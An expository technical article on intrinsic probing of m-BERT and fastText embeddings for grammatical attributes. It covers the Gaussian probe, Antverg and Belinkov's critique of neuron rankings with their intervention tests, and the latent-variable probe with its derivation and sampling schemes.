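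Torroba Hennigen and colleagues plotted English verbs on the two m-BERT dimensions they found most informative about tense using the probe, and drew the fitted Gaussians as contour lines over the points. The past and present words form two largely separate clouds. The positions and shapes of the contours are more trustworthy than their size because of the divisor. An ellipse meant to contain 95% of a value's words would contain about 92% for the English present tense, but only about 69% for a value with 1,000 training words.

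A single Gaussian also has just one peak. If a language's plural nouns formed two clusters, say because it has two common plural endings, the fitted mean could fall in the empty space between them, and the contours would be centred where there are no words. Plotting the words on top of the contours is the simplest check. The 2020 paper includes a case where the fit is poor. Two fastText dimensions are informative about number in Portuguese, but the words don't form Gaussian clouds on them, and the Gaussian probe did not favour the pair. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found it only by fitting a mixture of the Gaussian and a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails.

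## What the Gaussian probe found in BERT and fastText

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ran the Gaussian probe on 36 languages, comparing fastText's vectors with those from the last layer of m-BERT. They concluded that both models concentrate grammatical information in a small part of the vector, and that fastText does so more than m-BERT. About 10 of fastText's 300 dimensions were enough for a typical attribute, compared with about 35 of m-BERT's 768. These counts depend on how they scored a set of dimensions and on how well Gaussians fit the vectors.

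### The experiment

Number is the only attribute tested in all 36 languages. Persian and Afrikaans were tested only for number, English for number and tense, and Czech for ten attributes. Twenty-nine of the languages are Indo-European, so the study's averages mostly describe that family.

For each language, they used the main treebank with its existing training, validation and test splits, and scored the 50 selected dimensions on the test words. The minimum of 100 word types (distinct forms) per value sometimes removed a whole attribute. Portuguese lost definiteness, for example, because it marks it only on its few articles. They also dropped the Spanish future tense because it was too rare in the treebank's texts.

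The three parts of the data contain different sentences, but a common word can appear in all of them, so the 2020 scores partly reflect performance on words the probe had already seen. This overlap helps a probe that learns individual words, especially with fastText, which gives a form the same vector every time. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), a study of 42 languages with fastText as a baseline, avoided the problem by sampling its data so that no target word appeared in more than one part.

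### A score that cannot fall

The 2020 study reports *lower-bound* versions of accuracy and NMI, in which a set of dimensions receives the best score achieved by any of its subsets. If a probe's NMI estimates are 0.20, 0.31, 0.28 and 0.15 as it grows from one to four dimensions, the lower-bound figures are 0.20, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.31. This is justified because the larger sets still contain the two dimensions that produced 0.31, and a better probe could ignore the rest. A set of 50 dimensions has about $10^{15}$ subsets, so the comparison presumably covers only those that the greedy search passed through.

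This is reasonable as a statement about information, but it makes the curves harder to interpret. A lower-bound curve goes flat either when the remaining dimensions add nothing new or when they do add something but the probe is getting worse. The counts of 10 and 35 come from the points where such curves level off.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues prioritized NMI over accuracy because of cases like Latin, where the probe's average accuracy of 65% only matched the majority baseline. That baseline is an average across attributes whose individual baselines differ widely. By the study's test counts, always answering "indicative" is right for 84% of the Latin words with a mood label, while always answering "accusative" is right for only 37% of those with a case label. An accuracy of 65% would therefore be poor for mood but quite good for case. For either attribute, an NMI of zero means that the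 probe learned nothing useful from the vector.

The near-zero score for Latin probably reflects the probe's limits more than the vectors' content. Latin marks case and number in its endings, and fastText builds its vectors partly from spelling, so it would be odd if they contained nothing about either. But the Latin training set is smaller than its validation set, with only 231 dative words and 138 imperfective verbs, and the probe does worst when data are scarce. The lower-bound score also understates how badly the probe did, because the empty set counts as a subset and scores about zero.

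### Ten dimensions and thirty-five

With two dimensions, fastText's lower-bound NMI averaged 0.306 across languages and attributes, about twice m-BERT's. With 50 dimensions, the gap between them was only 0.053. fastText gained little after the first 10 dimensions, and for some attributes and languages its best two gave half as much information as 50. m-BERT improved substantially from two dimensions to 10 and again from 10 to 50. In the study's terms, grammar is highly focal in fastText and more dispersed in m-BERT.

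The study set no formal threshold for how many dimensions are "enough". For m-BERT, the claim is that 35 dimensions capture a reasonable amount of information and that adding more brings diminishing returns. Accuracy followed the same pattern, with an even smaller gap between the models when many dimensions were used. The probe was also about as accurate with 50 dimensions as with the full vector, but that comparison would mean more with a different probe, since the Gaussian probe's performance can deteriorate badly on full vectors.

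In the plots of English tense, the two best fastText dimensions separate past from present verbs more cleanly than the two best m-BERT dimensions do. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suggest that m-BERT makes up part of the difference because each added dimension separates the values further, which a two-dimensional plot can't show.

The fitting formula could explain part of the gap, because its shrinkage lowers m-BERT's scores more than fastText's. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the shrinkage is slight in the many treebanks with tens of thousands of words per value, and accuracy shows the same trend. So the direction of the finding seems more reliable than its size.

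At 50 dimensions, fastText scored higher than m-BERT on most attributes. This comparison measures how much a Gaussian probe can extract from 50 coordinates. It can't mean that fastText vectors contain more information about grammar, since Pimentel and colleagues showed that an m-BERT vector in principle keeps everything in its sentence. The scores also depend on the choice of axes, because information spread over many coordinates may still lie along a single direction.

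The study covers only m-BERT's last layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, across six languages. Linear probes predicted inflection with over 90% accuracy at most depths in five of the languages, and with roughly 80–90% in Turkish. Inflection is therefore easy to predict from layers well before the last, but because these probes used whole vectors, the results don't show whether earlier layers concentrate the information in fewer dimensions.

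### Where m-BERT did better

The only exceptions to this pattern were the Indic languages, Hindi and Urdu, where m-BERT was already ahead of fastText at two dimensions. The 2020 paper doesn't explain this. One plausible reason is that many Hindi and Urdu nouns, such as Hindi "ghar" ("house"), are spelled the same in the direct case and in the oblique case, which is used before postpositions. The case of these nouns is clear only from the surrounding words, but fastText gives each spelling the same vector in every context.

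m-BERT also did better on animacy, gender and number once the probe had 50 dimensions. Context may help here too, as with the verb "make", whose number depends on its subject. But this can't be the full story, because case forms are ambiguous in many languages and fastText still came out ahead on case. Case tends to have the most values and therefore the fewest training words for each, which makes m-BERT's larger Gaussians especially hard to fit. That could have cancelled out an advantage from context. The animacy result also rests on only six languages, five of them Slavic.

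### Non-Gaussian dimensions and falling estimates

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues named the Gaussian assumption as the probe's main limitation. For example, the probe missed the pair of fastText dimensions for Portuguese number that a Gaussian–Cauchy mixture found. The counts of 10 and 35 therefore include only dimensions that suit this probe, and a more flexible probe might need fewer dimensions or extract more information.

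They also plotted the raw NMI estimates for grammatical case in five randomly chosen languages next to the lower-bound estimates. The raw estimates rose and then fell as the search added dimensions. Adding dimensions can't reduce the true mutual information, so the probe must have caused the decline.

Stańczak and colleagues later measured the problem on random sets of m-BERT dimensions. The Gaussian probe's NMI averaged −0.15 with 10 dimensions, −1.20 with 50 and −1,067 with all 768. For an attribute with two equally likely values, −1,067 means an average loss of more than a thousand bits per word, compared with one bit for ignoring the vector and giving each value a probability of 50%. The full vectors did contain the information, since a linear classifier averaged 0.78 on them.

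Stańczak and colleagues blamed non-Gaussian dimensions for the collapse, but small training sets may also have contributed. When a value has fewer training words than the vector has dimensions, the fitted Gaussian has almost no spread in many directions, so new words appear extremely far from the average. Their cutoff was only 20 occurrences per value, so they may have included many such cases. The problem was much less likely with the greedily chosen sets of 2020, which had at most 50 dimensions and at least 100 word types per value.

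*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) offers another way to treat a falling estimate, by defining information relative to a model that may be wrong and has limited data. Under that definition, extra input can leave the model more uncertain, so a falling curve needs no correction. The curve describes what this probe can do with these training words. The lower-bound scores instead estimate the minimum amount of information present, which is more useful for comparing representations.

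### What a small sufficient set shows

If ten dimensions predict an attribute about as well as fifty, a small set is enough for prediction. The other dimensions may also contain the information, since the greedy search returns one set and tends to pass over dimensions that nearly duplicate ones it has already chosen.

Later work suggests that any one of several sets of dimensions is often enough. Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, trained an English BERT on eight language-understanding tasks and made predictions from randomly chosen pairs of its final dimensions. On sentiment classification, the five best pairs scored between 94.2% and 94.8% on test data, compared with 94.8% for all 768 dimensions. The exception was a harder inference task, where the best pairs reached about 75% and the full vector 83.2%. Training adjusted the whole model to each task, which probably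 copied the answer into many dimensions, so these results are weaker evidence about vectors that haven't been adapted to a task.

*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two recent text-embedding models lost very little classification performance when their vectors were cut to the first 8 dimensions, without any search for useful dimensions. Redundancy varied a lot, however. In another comparison, cutting vectors to 128 dimensions lowered the score of one of these models by about 0.8 points and that of an older-style model by about 13.

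The closest recent parallel in grammar is Wang, Qiu and colleagues' *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which trained linear probes on the internal states of models such as Llama 3.1 8B to tell grammatical sentences from corrupted ones. Probes worked well even with about ten units, chosen from all layers by a sparsity penalty. Random sets of the same size also carried some of the signal, but the advantage of the chosen sets grew as the sets got smaller.

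The retrained probes of Stańczak and colleagues gave a similar result for morphosyntax in m-BERT. On six attributes, random sets of 100 dimensions averaged an NMI of 0.52, compared with 0.81 for the full vector. So a random eighth of the vector gives well over half of what a probe can extract from all of it. "Focal" is a fair description if it means that some dimensions are much more informative than others, but the rest still carry information.

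A successful probe also does not show that the language model uses the dimensions the probe selected. Antverg and Belinkov could usually set 200 to 300 dimensions of m-BERT's last layer to zero without changing the words it predicted, and it made no clear difference whether they started from the top or the bottom of a ranking. This question hardly applies to fastText, because it has no later layers that could use its vectors.

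## The 2021 objection that a good probe is not a good ranking

The 2020 study used the Gaussian probe both to choose dimensions and to measure how much information the chosen dimensions contain. Dalvi and colleagues had done much the same with linear classifiers. Antverg and Belinkov raised two objections to this practice in 2021.

A probe's final score depends on both its ranking of dimensions and its classifier. A strong classifier can be accurate even with badly chosen dimensions, and excellent dimensions can make up for a mediocre classifier. If the Gaussian probe does better on its own top 50 dimensions than a linear probe does on its own top 50, it may have found better dimensions, or it may just make better use of any given set.

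The second objection is that a representation can encode information that the language model never uses. Antverg and Belinkov therefore wanted rankings to pass a further test. Changing the top-ranked dimensions should change the words the model predicts, but only in the attribute under study.

### A ranking that needs no probe

To have a ranking that belongs to neither classifier, Antverg and Belinkov introduced one based only on averages. Let $q(v)$ be the average vector of the training words with value $v$. The score of each dimension is its entry in

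$$r = \sum_{v,\,v'} \left| q(v) - q(v') \right|$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and the absolute value applies to each coordinate separately. For a two-way attribute such as English number, this just orders the dimensions by the gap between their singular and plural averages. They called the method Probeless. It takes one pass over the data and a sort.

The mean-difference ranking does not account for how widely the words are spread around their averages. If singular and plural words average −1 and +1 on a dimension with a standard deviation of 5, it predicts number with only 58% accuracy. A dimension with averages of −0.5 and +0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would give 99%, but it ranks lower because its averages are closer together. The ranking also scores each dimension alone, so in the earlier worked example it would miss the pair that the greedy search found.

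### Every ranking with both classifiers

The experiment covered Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish, with 13 attributes, including part of speech. Few languages mark all 13, so there were 52 combinations of language and attribute. Antverg and Belinkov used m-BERT's vectors from layers 2, 7 and 12 for each combination, giving 156 configurations, and repeated the work with XLM-R.

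The 2021 paper compared the Gaussian ranking, a weight-based ranking and the mean-difference ranking, each in its normal order and in reverse, along with a random order. It tested all seven orders with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier, measuring accuracy on the first $k$ dimensions for $k$ up to 150. Every ranking was therefore tested with at least one classifier that had not been used to produce it.

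The weight-based ranking modified the one by Dalvi and colleagues, which takes an equal number of dimensions for each value of the attribute. If one value has ten important dimensions and another has only two, splitting the first ten places equally includes three unimportant dimensions and leaves out five important ones. Antverg and Belinkov instead sorted dimensions by their average absolute weight across values, which worked better in early trials.

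A clustering algorithm, set to find three groups, sorted the 156 configurations by their accuracy curves. Almost half followed the desired pattern, in which, with every classifier, every ranking in its normal order beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking.

In another group, the Gaussian classifier was so strong that the order hardly mattered. Beyond a certain number of dimensions, it was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier was with its own best dimensions. Anyone who judged rankings by accuracy alone would therefore rate the worst dimensions above the best ones.

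In the remaining configurations, by contrast, the Gaussian classifier's accuracy stalled early or started to fall, in some cases below that of always guessing the most common value. The linear classifier did better even with reversed rankings. Antverg and Belinkov explained these failures by saying that, for some attributes, few or no dimensions are both informative and roughly Gaussian, a limitation already acknowledged in the 2020 paper. Results for XLM-R were very similar, and most configurations fell into the same group as in m-BERT.

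Within a single classifier, however, all three methods tended to rank informative dimensions near the top. Each classifier was significantly more accurate with a ranking in its normal order than with a random order, and significantly more accurate with a random order than with the reversed ranking. In every configuration, the three top-100 lists also shared more dimensions than the 1.7 expected from random lists, and the weight-based and mean-difference rankings usually overlapped most.

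### Accuracy from memorised words

Overall, the Gaussian classifier was more accurate than the linear classifier. It was significantly better with six of the seven orders at 10 dimensions, and with five at both 50 and 150 dimensions. Stańczak and colleagues later found a similar advantage in accuracy when they gave several probes the same random sets of m-BERT dimensions, a comparison that did not involve rankings.

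Antverg and Belinkov suspected that part of this advantage came from memorising words. They tested this with Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control task, which assigns every word type a random label. "Walked" might always count as present and "runs" always as past. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words from its training data. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 92% on tense and 80% on random labels has a selectivity of 12 points, and much of its accuracy on tense could come from memorisation.

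Once the sets of dimensions passed a certain size, the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one in every configuration and with every ranking. One likely reason is that the Gaussian classifier has many more parameters. With 150 dimensions, it has 150 averages and 11,325 covariance entries for each value, while a linear classifier has 151 weights.

Memorising helps most with part of speech, because pronouns, determiners and other function words are few and recur very often. For most part-of-speech configurations, the Gaussian classifier did well even with reversed rankings.

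Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers on the real task, not that it did. It still weakens the 2020 accuracy figures, because the same words could appear in that study's training and test data. It may also affect the choice of dimensions, since a greedy search that scores sets on words seen in training will favour dimensions that help the probe recognise those words, whether or not they encode tense or number.

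### Small sets and large sets

A fair comparison of rankings uses the same classifier for each. With small sets of dimensions, the linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with the ranking derived from it. As the sets grew, the linear ranking eventually did better. When each classifier used its own ranking, the Gaussian pairing was likewise significantly better at 10 and 50 dimensions, and the linear pairing at 150. The mean-difference ranking gave decent accuracy but usually did worse than the other two.

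Antverg and Belinkov offered two explanations for the Gaussian ranking's decline. The greedy search checks every set of one dimension but a shrinking share of the possible sets as set size grows, so it becomes more likely to miss the best set. The search can also miss informative dimensions whose distributions are far from Gaussian.

The oversized divisor in the probe's covariance formula could be a third cause, because it can make the search pick useless dimensions over weakly informative ones. After the search has selected a few dozen strong dimensions, most of the remaining ones are weak. NeuroX adapted its code, including the divisor, from Antverg and Belinkov's, so their rankings probably had the same problem.

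### Changing a word's tense from inside the model

To find out which dimensions m-BERT uses, Antverg and Belinkov gave it complete sentences. At layer 2, 7 or 12, they changed the vectors of all words that carried the attribute, then let the remaining layers run. The model normally predicts the word already in each position, so they could check whether the change altered that prediction, and how.

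A change counted as successful if the new word had the same dictionary form but a different value of the attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" is a success. Changing it to "make" is a failure because the tense is the same, and changing it to "prepared" is a failure because the verb is different. The altered model could produce any word, so its output had no treebank labels and was analysed with the spaCy software package instead. This limited the test to English, Spanish and French.

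Setting dimensions to zero, a common intervention, was uninformative. In layer 2, m-BERT tolerated the loss of about 400 dimensions, even more than in its last layer, and the choice of ranking again made no clear difference. Its errors were mostly common words such as "and" or, after 600 to 700 dimensions were zeroed, meaningless punctuation.

Antverg and Belinkov then tried pushing the vector from one value towards another. For a word with value $v$ and a target value $v'$, they changed each selected dimension $j$ by

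$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q(v')_j - q(v)_j\big)$$

The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is largest for the top-ranked dimension and falls to zero for the lowest-ranked. They tried maximum values from 1 to 12 on development data and chose 8.

Pushing the dimensions worked much better than zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, zeroing the top 50 dimensions of the mean-difference ranking changed 1% of predictions and never produced the right word in the other gender. Pushing the same 50 dimensions changed 49% of predictions, and 37% were the right word in the other gender. With the ranking reversed, pushing had no effect on the model's output.

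The success rate rose as they changed more dimensions and then levelled off. The table shows their average results at that point over 24 cases (eight combinations of language and attribute in each of three layers). The number of changed dimensions is in parentheses. The last row covers separate models for English, Spanish and French.

| Model | Weight-based ranking | Gaussian ranking | Mean-difference ranking |
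|---|---|---|---|
| m-BERT | 21% (93) | 16% (91) | 25% (59) |
| XLM-R | 20% (79) | 9% (90) | 20% (51) |
| Single-language models | 36% (51) | 32% (53) | 36% (33) |

In m-BERT, the mean-difference ranking had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 cases and the weight-based ranking in the other five. The Gaussian ranking came last every time in XLM-R but was much closer to the others in the single-language models. For English tense, the weight-based ranking came first in every model and layer, contrary to the general trend.

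Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the mean-difference ranking tends to select dimensions that the model uses, and that the Gaussian probe's high accuracy came more from its classifier than from its ranking. They also noted that the mean-difference ranking produced many errors unrelated to the attribute, so its dimensions also affect other properties of the word.

### The intervention also favours one ranking

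Pushing a dimension moves it by a multiple of the gap between its averages, and the mean-difference ranking puts the dimensions with the largest gaps first. For a two-way attribute and a given number of dimensions, no other ranking can move the vector further. The experiment therefore has a weakness much like the one Antverg and Belinkov found in probing, because the test resembles one of the methods being compared. A larger push would by itself change more words, producing both more successes and more unrelated errors, and the mean-difference ranking did have the highest error rate.

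The Gaussian ranking is at a particular disadvantage. It can select a dimension whose average is the same for both values because it helps cancel noise in another dimension, as dimension 2 did in the worked example. The push leaves such a dimension unchanged, whether or not the model uses it.

The size of the push is another reason for caution. If singular and plural words average −1 and +1 on the top-ranked dimension, with a standard deviation of 1, a typical singular word ends up at +15, which is 14 standard deviations above the plural average. A successful change shows that later layers respond to movement in that direction, but they may respond differently to such an extreme vector than to ordinary ones.

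This makes the difference between the rankings weaker evidence about what the model uses. Zeroing dimensions doesn't depend on the gap between averages, and the rankings performed about equally badly under that test. The Gaussian ranking is still unsupported, because none of the intervention results favour it.

### What the probe's defenders can reply

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues defined their aim as finding dimensions that correlate with linguistic structure. Evidence that a model ignores some of these dimensions doesn't conflict with that aim. But their paper also suggested that small sets of dimensions could help people analyse a network's decision process, and for that purpose it matters whether the network uses them.

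The result for small sets is a better defence against the first objection. The 2020 study never selected more than 50 dimensions, and its most quoted figure for m-BERT is 35. In small sets, the Gaussian ranking helped even a linear classifier that had no part in producing it, the kind of evidence Antverg and Belinkov had asked for. The set size at which the weight-based ranking catches up varies, so this doesn't vindicate every set of 35 or 50, but the 2020 search was at least in the range where the Gaussian ranking does well.

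The information estimates also don't require the best possible ranking. If a set of dimensions predicts case well on held-out words, those dimensions contain information about case, however the researchers found them. The comparison between fastText and m-BERT is more vulnerable to the objection, because it assumes that the search came about equally close to the best set in both kinds of vector.

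Some newer evidence makes the Gaussian assumption look more plausible. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examined how single dimensions of GPT-2 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model are distributed within categories such as emotions and news topics. On every dataset, over 90% of dimensions had distributions within 10 percentage points of a normal curve. But the tails were somewhat heavy, and the test didn't check whether sets of dimensions are jointly Gaussian, which the Gaussian probe requires.

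Stańczak and colleagues, who included all three people who wrote the 2020 paper, later acknowledged that they scored probes by estimated information, although intrinsic probing aims to find out how a representation is organised. They kept the scores because they saw no simple way to evaluate probes against that aim systematically and without bias.

### Comparing rankings by consensus

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, tried to avoid classifiers altogether. They first showed that accuracy is a poor measure of a ranking's quality. A linear classifier trained on 30 random BERT dimensions was 81% accurate on parts of speech, compared with 91–95% for dimensions chosen by four ranking methods. With 100 dimensions, random choice reached 92% and the four methods reached 95–98%. The ranking with the highest scores was itself derived from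 a linear classifier.

Fan and colleagues instead compared the methods with each other. They used six methods to rank the dimensions of BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same general design) and XLM-R for English parts of speech and other categories. For each method, they merged the lists from the other methods, giving more points to dimensions near the top, and compared the merged list with the method's own. The score is the number of dimensions found in both lists, divided by the number found in either.

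On BERT's parts of speech, the mean-difference ranking scored highest, at 0.532, or about 35 shared dimensions for lists of 50. The Gaussian ranking scored lowest, at 0.169, or about 14 shared dimensions. Random lists scored 0.021, or about 2. The Gaussian ranking was also last for parts of speech in every layer tested of RoBERTa and XLM-R. Fan and colleagues said the Gaussian ranking's value needs further investigation.

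The vote doesn't show that the Gaussian ranking is wrong. Three of the six methods are linear classifiers that differ only in their penalties, and two of those shared up to 64% of their dimensions. Fan and colleagues acknowledged that a group of similar methods could skew the result. They thought the possibility of a method finding a valid but entirely different set was more theoretical than practical.

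That worry seems practical for a greedy search, which tends to skip near-duplicates that most other methods can rank highly. In the worked example, the greedy search chose dimensions 1 and 2, while the mean-difference ranking would choose 1 and 3. The two selections share one of the three dimensions they cover, for a score of 0.33, and the greedy selection is more accurate. NeuroX's version of the Gaussian ranking also scores dimensions on training words. If Fan and colleagues used it, as their reference to the toolkit suggests, that scoring could partly explain the low agreement.

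*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected BERT units that separate human text from the output of particular language models, once with a sparse linear classifier and once by each unit's individual predictive power. The two lists hardly overlapped. For four of the text generators, a probe restricted to the classifier's 58–74 units lost at most 0.11 percentage points, while a probe restricted to 238–784 individually selected units lost 0.52–6.90 points. The classifier's list may have done better because the probe was also linear, but selecting units that complement each other would produce the same result.

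### Set size and use by the model in later tests

One ranking's advantage over another often depends on the number of dimensions selected. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that weights from a sparse linear classifier select better units than mean differences for very small sets, but that mean differences generally select better units once the set reaches somewhere between five and ten. Mean differences did far worse in Antverg and Belinkov's probing experiments. In *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which predicts factual errors from a model's feed-forward units, selected units were more informative than random ones mainly in very small sets, and a few hundred random units recovered much of the signal. A ranking's quality is therefore easiest to test on small sets, where the Gaussian ranking did best.

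Tests of which dimensions a model uses have not identified a single best ranking either. Haider and colleagues zeroed the top 30% of dimensions for one emotion at a time and measured how often the model still recognised that emotion and the others. They did not test the Gaussian ranking.

| Ranking | GPT-2: target emotion | GPT-2: other emotions | Llama: target emotion | Llama: other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
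| Mean difference | −52 | −9 | −75 | −75 |
| Classifier weights | −5 | −2 | −18 | −17 |
| Average absolute activation | −74 | −10 | −81 | −51 |

The figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points. In GPT-2, the mean-difference ranking mostly found dimensions specific to the target emotion. In Llama, removing the dimensions it selected reduced accuracy equally for every emotion, so those dimensions were important to the model but not specific to the target emotion. The ranking with the largest effect on the target simply selected dimensions with large values.

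Dalvi and colleagues had seen something similar in translation and language models, according to the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021). Those models depended more on units found by an unsupervised ranking than on units linked to linguistic categories. The units found by the unsupervised ranking mostly tracked word position, punctuation and conjunctions. Removing a ranking's top dimensions can therefore badly damage a model even if the ranking is a poor guide to where tense or number is encoded.

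## The latent-variable probe of 2022 and training one classifier for all subsets

Antverg and Belinkov traced several of the Gaussian probe's failures to dimensions that a Gaussian fits badly. In 2022, Stańczak and colleagues published a probe that does not make the Gaussian assumption.

The latent-variable probe is an ordinary linear classifier trained on random subsets of dimensions. Each training step picks a subset, sets all other dimensions to zero, and adjusts the weights to predict the attribute from those that remain. After many steps, a single set of weights works tolerably well for any subset, so a greedy search can score any number of subsets without retraining.

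The Gaussian probe is generative. It models the vectors themselves, and the probe for any subset of dimensions can be derived from it algebraically. The latent-variable probe is discriminative. It models the probability of each value directly and assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, so the probes for subsets can't be derived algebraically and must be approximated through training.

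### The subset as a hidden variable

A latent variable is a quantity in a statistical model that nobody observes. Here it is the set $C$ of dimensions that the classifier may use. Given $C$, the probe sets the other dimensions of $h$ to zero, computes a weighted sum for each value, and turns the sums into probabilities with the softmax function, as logistic regression does. The full model averages over every possible set:

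$$p_\theta(v \mid h) = \sum_{C \subseteq D} p_\theta(v \mid h_C)\, p(C)$$

The prior $p(C)$ is uniform, so each of the $2^{768}$ sets of m-BERT dimensions has the same prior probability. The classifier uses the same weights $\theta$ for every set.

The sum is needed only for training. To test a particular set of dimensions afterwards, an analyst zeroes the others and computes $p_\theta(v \mid h_C)$ directly.

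### Deriving the bound

Training would ideally maximise the logarithm of this sum over the training words, but the sum has about $10^{231}$ terms. Stańczak and colleagues replaced it with a lower bound that random samples can estimate. The bound uses a second distribution over sets, $q_\phi(C)$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$. For one word, multiplying and dividing by $q_\phi$ turns the sum into an average over sets drawn from $q_\phi$:

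$$\log \sum_C p_\theta(v, C \mid h) = \log \sum_C q_\phi(C)\,\frac{p_\theta(v, C \mid h)}{q_\phi(C)} = \log \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(v, C \mid h)}{q_\phi(C)}\right]$$

Jensen's inequality then allows the logarithm to move inside the average. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The numbers 0.99 and 0.01 average 0.5, whose base-2 logarithm is −1, while their own logarithms average −3.33. Applied to the expression above, the inequality gives

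$$\log \sum_C p_\theta(v, C \mid h) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(v \mid h_C)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p(C)\big] + \mathrm{H}(q_\phi)$$

The middle term is constant because the prior is uniform. Training therefore maximises the average log-probability of the correct value over sampled sets, plus the entropy $\mathrm{H}(q_\phi)$, which is large when the sampling is spread over many sets.

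The bound arguably suits intrinsic probing better than the likelihood it replaces, because maximising it favours weights that work acceptably for every set. Suppose one classifier gives the correct value a probability of 0.99 with half of the sets and 0.01 with the other half, while another gives it 0.5 with every set. Their likelihoods are the same, but if $q_\phi$ samples all sets equally, the bound is −3.33 bits for the first classifier and −1 bit for the second.

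This holds only while the sampling stays spread out over the subsets. Training also adjusts $q_\phi$, and it could raise the bound by sampling only the better half of the subsets, which would lower the entropy by one bit.

### Why the entropy term is scaled down

The entropy of 768 independent fair coin flips is 768 bits, while perfectly predicting a two-way attribute gains at most about one bit per word. At full strength, the entropy term would therefore largely prevent $q_\phi$ from favouring useful dimensions. Raising the chance of sampling one dimension from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the entropy by 0.53 bits, and hardly any single dimension improves the average prediction by that much.

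Stańczak and colleagues multiplied the entropy by 0.01, which they found slightly improved performance. The same change in one dimension's chance of being sampled then lowers the objective by only 0.005 bits. The objective is still a lower bound on the likelihood, because entropy is never negative here and shrinking it can only lower the total. The bound is looser, and the sampling can concentrate on dimensions that predict the attribute. This may well help a greedy search, which mostly scores sets of such dimensions.

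Without an entropy term, the best $q_\phi$ would sample the same set every time. The linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues is the special case in which $q_\phi$ always samples all the dimensions. Its weights are fitted to the full vector, so zeroing dimensions at test time gives it a kind of input that was absent from training.

### Gradients from five random sets

The classifier's weights are the easy part to train, since $q_\phi$ does not depend on them. Training draws $M$ sets and averages the usual gradients:

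$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(v \mid h_C)\big] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\!\left(v \mid h_{C^{(m)}}\right)$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, one based on random samples. Stańczak and colleagues used five sets, which had worked adequately in small trials. (Their printed formula leaves out the division by $M$, presumably by mistake, since they call the estimate unbiased.) For a sampled set $C$, the gradient for the weight that links dimension $j$ to value $u$ is

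$$\big(\mathbb{1}[u = v] - p_\theta(u \mid h_C)\big)\, h_j$$

if $j$ is in $C$, and zero otherwise. A step therefore changes the weights of the sampled dimensions by an amount that depends on the classifier's error with that set. Apart from regularisation, it leaves the other weights alone.

The parameters of $q_\phi$ are harder to train because they affect the prediction only through which sets come up, and one cannot differentiate through a random draw. Stańczak and colleagues used the REINFORCE method, which rests on the identity $\nabla q = q\,\nabla \log q$:

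$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(v \mid h_C)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(v \mid h_C)\ \nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(C)\big]$$

This is again an average over sampled sets. If $q_\phi$ includes each dimension independently, the derivative of $\log q_\phi(C)$ for a dimension is 1 minus its inclusion probability when the dimension is in the set, and the negative of that probability otherwise.

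Suppose a dimension has an inclusion probability of one half, and the log-probability of the correct value is −0.2 with it and −1 without it. A sample with the dimension contributes −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 to the gradient, and a sample without it contributes −1 × −0.5 = 0.5. The average is 0.2, so training raises the dimension's chance of inclusion, as it should. But the two contributions have opposite signs, and 767 other dimensions are changing at the same time. With five sets per estimate, the gradient for any one dimension must be very noisy.

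Stańczak and colleagues ran the same kind of greedy search as in 2020, instead of using the rough ranking of dimensions that the trained sampling parameters would provide.

### Poisson and conditional Poisson sampling

Stańczak and colleagues tried two forms of $q_\phi$, both from survey sampling theory. Both give each dimension a positive weight $w_d = e^{\phi_d}$.

In Poisson sampling, each dimension enters the set independently with probability $w_d/(1+w_d)$. Conditional Poisson sampling fixes the size of the set in advance, and the probability of each set of that size is proportional to the product of its dimensions' weights.

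With three dimensions of weights 1, 2 and 3, the coins come up heads with probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The chance of drawing exactly dimensions 2 and 3 is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac12\right) \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac14$$

If the size is fixed at two, there are three possible sets, with products $1 \times 2 = 2$, $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$. The same set now has probability $6/(2+3+6) = 6/11$.

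| Set | Product of weights | Poisson | Conditional Poisson, size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 1/24 | |
| {1} | 1 | 1/24 | |
| {2} | 2 | 2/24 | |
| {3} | 3 | 3/24 | |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 2/24 | 2/11 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 3/24 | 3/11 |
| {2, 3} | 6 | 6/24 | 6/11 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 6 | 6/24 | |

Fixing the size also changes how often each dimension appears. Dimension 1 is in half of all Poisson samples but only 5/11 of those with two dimensions. *Sharp exponential inequalities in survey sampling* (2016) warns against confusing the two probabilities.

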